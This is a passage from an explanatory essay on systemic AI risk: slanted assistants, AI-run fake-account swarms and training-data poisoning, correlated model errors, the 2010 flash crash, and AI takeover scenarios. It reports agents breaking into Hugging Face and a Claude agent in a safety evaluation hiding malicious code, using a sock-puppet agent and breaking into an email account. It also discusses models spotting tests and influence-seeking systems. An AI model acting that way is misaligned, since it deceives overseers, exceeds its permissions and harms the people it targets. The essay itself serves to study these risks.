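Outsiders can look for those traces by asking an assistant the same questions every week and comparing the answers. The slanted assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, so an auditor who had 200 similar conversations would almost certainly see it at least once (1 − 0.966²⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%). One mention would not be enough to show a slant, so the auditor would have to compare the rate with that of an earlier version or another model. An audit from blank accounts could also miss a slant that, like this one, depends on the information the assistant has about each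 user. Grok's unprompted remarks about "white genocide" were far cruder, and users spotted them within hours.

### One operator behind many accounts

A slanted assistant speaks to people under its own name, but an operator can also use AI to run social media accounts that pose as ordinary people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and work towards a shared goal. The agents vary what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. This definition is narrower than the general sense of "swarm", which is many agents working at the same time.

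They first argue that language models could lower the cost of influence campaigns. Older campaigns relied on simple bots, which repeated themselves, or on paid staff, who were expensive. A language model can write as thousands of different people, so one operator could run a campaign that once needed an office full of staff.

The accounts then join real communities. Software can map who follows whom, find a group that might be receptive and pick up its slang and concerns. An account might discuss football for months before it mentions an election. Each account has its own style and posting times, so detection systems that look for identical messages can miss it.

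Once inside, the accounts can create a false consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Suppose a town's online forum has 200 active members, of whom 30 (15%) want to close a road to cars. If an operator adds 60 accounts that all support the closure, 90 of 260 apparent members (35%) now seem to want it, because readers count one person's opinion 60 times. The operator can also test many versions of a message and spread whichever gets the best response.

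Finally, the text may still have effects after the campaign ends, because later models may train on it. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that they are meant for the programs that gather training data.

The evidence for these steps is uneven:

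| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI writes material for a campaign | At least one documented state-backed case |
| AI holds conversations with voters | Reports of both open campaigns and covert operations |
| AI accounts coordinate with little human direction | No clear evidence at scale |
| A false consensus created by AI changes opinions | No measurement in a real campaign |
| Planted text changes later models | Websites that appear to exist for this purpose, with an uncertain effect |

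In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) describe a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. They find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, in which people supply local knowledge and judgement while AI translates and produces content in volume.

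Earlier campaigns also struggled to reach people. During Russia's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI would make such a campaign cheaper and its accounts more convincing, but it would not automatically put the posts in front of undecided voters. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the operation aimed to spread distrust as well as to persuade. The discovery of a swarm might even spread distrust, if it led people to conclude that nobody online was real.

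Planting text to change the answers a model gives everyone about a war differs from planting text to teach it a backdoor, because the planted articles would have to compete with all the other articles on the war. They may have more effect on obscure subjects, where the model has little else to learn from.

Since real influence campaigns are hard to observe, some researchers simulate them. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an artificial social network with up to 100,000 AI agents. Most play civilians, while others play operators who post for the campaign with guidance from a hidden manager. A post can affect a civilian only if the network displays it and the civilian encounters it. A model then assesses the post, and a fixed rule determines how far the civilian's opinion moves.

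Olejnik and colleagues run the simulation again without the operators and compare the two:

lift = movement with operators − movement without them

In a hypothetical example, if trust in an election office falls by 5 points with the operators and by 2 without them, the campaign accounts for 3 points of the fall. The subtraction removes changes that would have happened anyway, which is very hard to do with a real campaign.

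The simulation can't show how persuadable real people are, because its designers choose the rule for how the simulated civilians change their views. Olejnik and colleagues say the lift does not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation is better suited to comparing defences. For example, a platform could keep the campaign and the civilians the same, change how its feed selects posts, and see how many civilians the campaign still reaches.

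Fake accounts are hard to detect partly because real users far outnumber them. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 100,000 are AI-run, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of real people. It would flag 90,000 AI accounts and 999,000 people, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts would be AI. Schroeder and colleagues therefore favour looking for groups of accounts that behave alike in ways unlikely to be chance. With this method, the platform also doesn't have to judge which opinions are true. The method can still fail, because a genuine protest also makes many people post about the same thing at once, and operators can learn to imitate one.

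Schroeder and colleagues also propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them. With a detector like the one above, most of those labels would go on real people's posts. Platforms also have a financial reason not to search thoroughly for fake accounts, which inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. The researchers suggest outside audits and removing noncompliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets, but acknowledge that governments could abuse such powers against platforms they dislike.

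None of this catches real people who post what a campaign's AI has written for them. Their accounts are genuine, and their opinions may be too.

### Sameness that nobody intends

Opinions can also converge without a campaign. In the experiment that asked for a city, a colour or a letter, two people gave the same answer 14% of the time when any answer would do, and two copies of one model did so 58% of the time. Suppose half of a population starts taking such answers from the same assistant. A quarter of all pairs of people would then both be using it. If every other pair still matched 14% of the time, the overall rate would rise to

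0.25 × 0.58 + 0.75 × 0.14 = 25%

Nobody minds if more people name Tokyo. It matters more when a group relies on its members making different mistakes. The average of many people's guesses is often better than most of the individual guesses, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, then n guesses are worth only

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured this correlation for forecasts. He gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and compared their forecasts with the outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. For human forecasters, Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

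The figure of 0.77 doesn't show that the models share a bias. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters who know nothing might choose probabilities around 50%, with independent random variation of about 20 points. If half the answers turn out to be yes, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86, because the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts. Averaging the three models still gains little, but this may be because the future is hard to predict.

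Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had passed into human forecasts. He used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they were also moving towards the truth. After he allowed for that, the crowd moved only 0.2 points towards the model for every 10 points between the model's forecast and the crowd's earlier one. The uncertainty ranged from about −0.3 to 0.7 points, so the effect could be zero. With so few questions, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed.

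The timing further weakens the test. The later forecasts are the first ones after 1 February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long and none could have consulted GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. The result is therefore better evidence about the first months of chatbots than about how people use them in late 2026.

Spiro also compared which subjects people and models tended to misjudge. Before ChatGPT, the human pattern already resembled the models' (correlation 0.87), but afterwards the resemblance disappeared. He suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training text. This is plausible, but the comparison covers five subject areas and only 60 questions from the later period.

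Metaculus users are also unlikely to copy a chatbot. Their crowd forecast had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model, so they had good reason to trust their own judgement. People who ask an assistant whether house prices will fall usually have no such record. A firm that wants its staff's independent views can ask them to write down an estimate before they consult a model. This takes a minute or two and keeps their estimates, with their different mistakes, from converging on one answer.

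## How a general system differs from narrow ones, and whether its failure could be catastrophic

Narrow systems can fail on a large scale, as happened in the CrowdStrike crashes of 2024 and the stoppage of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan. But a general-purpose model fails differently, and some researchers think the differences could make a failure catastrophic.

### Six differences

| | Narrow system | General-purpose system |
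|---|---|---|
| Sectors exposed to one fault | Usually one, plus those that depend on it | Any sector that uses the model |
| Kinds of error | Mostly tied to one task | Very varied, and hard to list in advance |
| Visibility of failure | Often obvious, such as a stopped car | Often hidden in a plausible answer |
| Ability to adapt or coordinate | Little beyond its task | Can try another approach and work with other agents |
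| Ease of replacement | Hard when it is part of a machine | Easy for one simple task, hard for dozens at once |
| Speed of repair | Slow if staff must visit each machine | About a day to restore an old version, possibly months for a fault from training |

A narrow system can hurt people outside its own sector. When a payments system fails, shops lose sales, but people can identify that connection in advance. If a general model has learned a false rule about a drug, the error can appear in a hospital's notes, an insurer's decisions and a student's essay, even though only the model connects them.

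Testers can work through many of the ways a driving program might fail because they know what it is for, but they can't do this for a model that people use for any task they choose. Bengio and colleagues call general models' abilities "jagged". For example, in early 2026 leading systems could answer expert science questions and still miscount the objects in a picture. So a hospital that has seen a model handle difficult cases well can't assume it will handle the easy ones.

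People notice at once when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, but they may not notice so quickly when a general system writes a wrong sentence in a patient's notes. Some failures of narrow systems are just as hard to see. For example, researchers found racial bias in hiring models only when they checked each position separately.

A robotaxi stops when it can't continue, but an agent built on a general model may try something else. Trying something else is useful if a website is down, but dangerous if the obstacle is a security control, as it was for the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

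Narrow systems are often harder to replace and repair than general ones. A city can't temporarily run Baidu's cars on a competitor's driving software, whereas a bank that has prepared can send its customers' questions to another general model within minutes. Moving forty different jobs at once, each adjusted to the old model's behavior, would be much harder. A hosted model is also usually quicker to repair than software on separate machines. But a fault from a general model's training can take much longer to remove, since there is no faulty line of code to delete.

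Narrow systems are also poor at recognising when something strange is happening, and some act very fast. The stock-market "flash crash" of 2010 shows how much damage this combination can do.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

That afternoon the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 998.5 points, or about 9%, and then regained much of the loss, all within about 36 minutes. In his statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a commissioner of the futures regulator, the CFTC, says that economic news from Europe had already made traders nervous and that sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth over $4 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies.

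The firm left the sale to a program that sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Much of the trading that afternoon came from fast trading programs passing the same contracts back and forth, so high volume didn't mean there were plenty of buyers, as it normally does. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that at the worst moment, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, fast traders accounted for over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

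The whole market was therefore trading about 55,000 contracts in a quarter of a minute. If it had continued at that rate for a full minute, the 9% rule would have made the program sell nearly 20,000 contracts in the next one:

0.09 × 4 × 55,000 = 19,800

Hardly anyone wanted to keep them.

The fall spread to the share market through arbitrage, which means profiting from a gap between two prices that ought to match. Futures had become cheap compared with the shares, so traders bought futures and sold shares. Between 2:41 and 2:44, futures fell about 3%, and a large fund that tracks the same index fell 3% too.

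An automatic pause halted the fall in futures. The Chicago exchange's system suspended E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 (IFM, 2011). Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. The contract was at its lowest price of the day when the pause began, and it recovered afterwards.

Many individual shares took longer to recover. Trading firms had set their own safety limits, and when prices moved too far, their programs stopped trading, which left very few buyers. Some shares sold for less than a penny and others for as much as $100,000. James Angel, a finance scholar, told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that bad price data made the crash worse, because the traders who normally buy during a fall can't do so without reliable prices. Each firm's limit was sensible for that firm, much as stopping is sensible for a single robotaxi.

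In Chilton's view, the fall had no single culprit. It was a cascade among programs that different firms had written for different purposes, so variety among the programs didn't prevent it. Regulators took nearly five months to explain those 36 minutes. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates the full findings to 30 September. Within two weeks of the fall, the stock exchanges had proposed a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved more than 10%, as Schapiro (2010), who chaired the stock-market regulator, told senators.

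A general model in charge of the sale might have detected the collapse and prompted a person to decide whether to continue. But a general model would be harder to pause without harm. Every E-mini trade passed through one exchange, which could stop them all and restart them five seconds later with little harm. The provider of a general model could switch it off everywhere, but every hospital and bank that relied on it would then have an outage, and doctors still wouldn't know which of last month's notes were wrong.

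### The argument for catastrophe

The argument that a general system's failure could be catastrophic rests on five premises:

1. Dependence: a few general systems will hold many critical functions, in fields such as health care, payments, electricity and defence.
2. Correlation: their failures will tend to coincide.
3. Surprise: a shared trigger will strike before anyone notices the fault.
4. No fallback: people will be unable to take over.
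5. Overload: the harm will exceed what societies can absorb.

Cost is the best reason to expect dependence on a few general models. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay on how AI is likely to spread through the economy, gives a hypothetical example in which automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, but a company can build one general model for $999 billion and adapt it to each task for $1 billion. Automating a hundred tasks would then cost $100 trillion separately but about $1.1 trillion with the general model, so nearly everyone would build on the few general models available.

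A model can be used in every hospital without performing a critical function. If it drafts letters while older software runs the ventilators, its failure is a nuisance. Figures on how many people and companies use AI don't measure how many critical functions would stop without it.

Copies of a model share mistakes, and separately built models do too, to some extent. Their safeguards may also fail together. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that developers increasingly combine several imperfect safety methods, which helps only to the extent that the methods fail under different conditions. For instance, if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, three different tests may all miss the same fault. In *AI in Government*, prue (2025) raises a similar concern about hardware. Most advanced AI runs on chips from one company, Nvidia, so a flaw in the chips' built-in software could disable models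 from rival providers.

Most of the measured correlations, however, come from giving models the same questions or tasks. A power company and a hospital use a model for different things, so a false rule about a drug won't interrupt the electricity supply. An outage or a malicious update could affect both at once, but no one seems to have measured how often ordinary mistakes would coincide across critical functions.

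A dangerous fault could well get past the tests before release. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. prue imagines several governments using similar models to interpret diplomatic messages and military movements. All the models mistake minor drills for preparations for war and recommend aggressive countermeasures, and officials who are used to good advice don't question it. (prue calls this scenario "somewhat absurd and imperfect".)

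A popular model gets far more testing from its users than any laboratory could give it. If a fault appears in one conversation in a million, and a billion people have one conversation each, about a thousand of them will see it. Wide use therefore protects against faults that depend on what one person types, but much less against faults that depend on the state of the world, because a war or a national blackout affects every copy on the same day. Developers would have to look for those faults in simulations, which a model might recognise as tests.

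Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI system could stop them from reversing the change. The lack of an alternative is a problem even if the system cooperates, because a firm that closed its call centre five years ago can't reopen it quickly. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that large numbers of fast AI systems could make the world hard for people to understand, and that people might automate the work of understanding a field before using AI in it.

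People only need to keep the most urgent work going until someone fixes the fault, and the major AI outages so far have lasted hours. Many hospitals and airlines already practise working without their computers. Most critical functions probably have some fallback today, but they could slowly lose it as experienced staff retire and nobody replaces them.

Overload is more plausible when several functions fail for a long time, because they depend on one another. Suppose a hospital has generator fuel for three days. It can cope with a two-day blackout, but in a five-day blackout it needs a delivery, which depends on working phones, roads and payments. Still, societies absorbed the CrowdStrike failure and have survived wars and pandemics that killed millions. If people can switch off or repair the failing system within a week, the failure is very unlikely to be worse than those, so overload depends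 heavily on there being no fallback.

The chance that all five premises hold is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Here each p is the probability that a premise holds if the ones before it do. If each is 50%, the result is about 3%, and if each is 80%, it is about 33%. Nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities, so moderate disagreements about each premise can lead to a large disagreement about the conclusion.

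### Accident and intent

In an accident, no person or system aims to cause the harm. The trading program that sold 75,000 contracts, for example, was not instructed to crash the market. In an intentional catastrophe, a person or an AI system chooses actions because they lead to the harmful result or to a goal that requires it. An AI system can be intentional in this sense without being conscious or malicious, as long as it chooses actions by their likely effect on a goal and tries others when those are blocked.

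An accidental catastrophe requires a lot of bad luck, since the fault has to appear when societies are least able to cope, whereas an attacker can wait for that moment. Accidental errors may also partly cancel out, and a system that fails by accident doesn't resist repair. Copies that work together can do great damage even if they don't make the same mistakes.

Accidents are much better documented. The clearest evidence of AI agents doing harm together is the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents were probably trying to pass a test. That is far from wanting to control a country, but a security team has to stop the attack either way.

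### Christiano's two stories and his 2026 warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways people could lose control without one machine suddenly outwitting its makers.

In the first story, AI becomes very good at goals that are easy to measure. Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and persuading people is easier than helping them find out what is true. A police force that used AI to improve its figures might end up discouraging complaints. People would correct such problems at first, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them and they would hand the corrections to AI as well. There might never be a day when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. The GPT-4o update, in which training on users' approval produced flattery, was a small,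 quickly reversed case of the same problem.

The second story is about systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and an influence-seeking system would score well because doing good work is a way to gain influence. Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many goals could lead a system to seek influence, while few would match what its developers intended. But training changes a model gradually, so the model might settle on doing the job straightforwardly before it is sophisticated enough to do anything else.

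Influence-seeking systems would behave well as long as misbehaviour would get them replaced. Their incentives would change once society could no longer recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might make a few systems fail, creating conditions that the other systems had never met in training. The other systems would then start to fail too, and frightened people would make things worse. People can rebuild after an ordinary accident, but in this case powerful influence-seeking systems would still be there, and people probably couldn't get rid of them.

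In comments on the post, Carl Shulman objected that a world halfway out of control would be unstable, because people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build more trustworthy AI and undo much of the manipulation. Donald Hobson argued that systems which learn by trial and error would cause several public scandals before they found a kind of harm that nobody noticed, and that mistrust would slow their adoption. Christiano had partly addressed this in the post, where he wrote that if people become good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to commit to a proper solution.

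In 2019 Christiano thought it most likely that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. By November 2026 he was far more worried. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the start of Christiano's Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions humans make today, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

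Christiano put the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk for the next year at nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed. These figures are roughly consistent, since a 50% risk spread evenly over three years would be about 21% a year (1 − 0.5^(1/3)), and he said that much of the risk lies further out.

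*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the path Christiano had in mind, in which AI speeds up AI research until a company has far more capable agents. A swarm of these agents gains control of the company and copies itself elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over internet infrastructure and overthrow the government. Unlike the 2019 stories, this one can begin before hospitals or armies depend on AI.

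In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports evidence that Christiano gave in Toronto. In a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub. When the software's human maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done, set up a second agent that posed as a user to support the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. This shows that an agent can deceive people to finish a task. Taking over a country would also require agents to keep a common aim for a long time while many people tried to stop them.

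Christiano's percentages are his own judgement, and no experiment produces a number like 10%. They carry weight because he has worked on the problem for many years and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and safety committee, although he was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, and that he admits few people share this view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. The recent speed of AI progress has changed the dates more than the argument, and it is still unsettled whether training produces agents that would seize power.

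### One decision-maker or many services

A takeover might end in a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and has effective control over major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

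One model running on many platforms is not a singleton in this sense, because its provider can retrain it or switch it off, and it has rivals. But Bostrom's definition doesn't require a central ruler. He says that if everyone powerful came to hold the same basic values, those people and their values would together count as an agency. Copies of one model could conceivably form a singleton if they held most of the important posts and pursued the same ends. Experiments so far have shown that copies share habits, such as the page titles they choose, but not that they share political aims.

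Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good because it could prevent arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. A race between AI companies is one example, and Christiano fears that a company that slowed down for safety might have its models stolen by a rival. The danger of a singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When one country is badly governed today, others can overtake it, its people can leave, and reformers can copy ideas from abroad. Under a bad singleton, no rival could overtake it, and people would have nowhere else to go or learn from. A widely used AI system that fails poses a lesser version of this problem. Countries that don't use it can help the ones that do, so a failure is easier to survive if some places have kept different systems.

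Bostrom considered it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to nation states and international bodies. This trend is fairly weak evidence. The United Nations can't overrule its most powerful members, and Bostrom himself notes that cryptography could make some kinds of singleton less likely.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected AI to develop as "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job. A translation service, for example, could draw on superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry without having any plans for the world. Other services would design and test new ones. Together, the services could do everything a single superintelligent agent could, so Drexler saw little practical reason to build such an agent. Different services could also compete and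 check one another's work, which makes collusion harder.

Events have partly supported this picture, since millions of separate AI instances now do particular jobs. But *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* points out that most of these jobs run on adapted versions of a few general models, so a problem in one base model could affect services throughout the economy. Services that share a base model are also much less able to check each other. The essay suggests that this danger is roughly offset because AI is easier to control when there are only a few developers. That may be true of known faults, but control over the developers is little help with a fault nobody has noticed.

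Critics also doubted that people would be content with separate services, since a unified agent might work better or give its owner an advantage over others. Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), called the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Drexler had anticipated some of this criticism, writing that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that services could help people build dangerous agents, and that interacting services might behave like an agent. The Hugging Face attack illustrates how hard the line is to draw, since each agent there had only one bounded job.

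Bostrom and Drexler may both be partly right, because there could be many services with one decision-maker above them. For the next few years, the number of independent base models the services run on probably matters more than the number of services.

### What each path needs

| Path | Premises it needs | A version that people could survive |
|---|---|---|
| A long stoppage of AI services | Dependence, correlation, no fallback, overload | A region's hospitals and banks lose AI for two days and work by hand |
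| The same bad advice to many leaders | Dependence, correlation, surprise, overload | Several governments get the same false alarm, and an analyst catches it |
| Slow loss of control through bad targets | Dependence, no fallback, overload | Crime figures improve for a year while surveys of victims don't |
| Correlated automation failure | All five | Automated services fail together in a storm, and staff restore them within a week |
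| Takeover from inside an AI company | Surprise, no fallback, overload, with coordination in place of correlation | Agents seize some of the company's computers, and staff shut them out |

Everyone would notice a long stoppage at once, so the harm from it doesn't depend on surprise. Bad advice could do damage even where a fallback exists, because leaders who believe the advice have no reason to use the fallback. The case for a takeover rests on fewer premises than the case for correlated automation failure, but it requires much more of the agents, which would have to be extremely capable, pursue a lasting common aim and avoid detection.

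Mild versions of several of these paths have already happened, in the AI outages of September 2026, the robotaxi jam in San Francisco and the Hugging Face attack. People learned something from each, as the stock exchanges did from the flash crash, but Christiano's worry about missing medium-sized warnings still applies to dependence on AI. A hospital can test its own dependence before any such warning by switching its AI systems off for a day, with extra staff on duty, and counting the tasks that stop.
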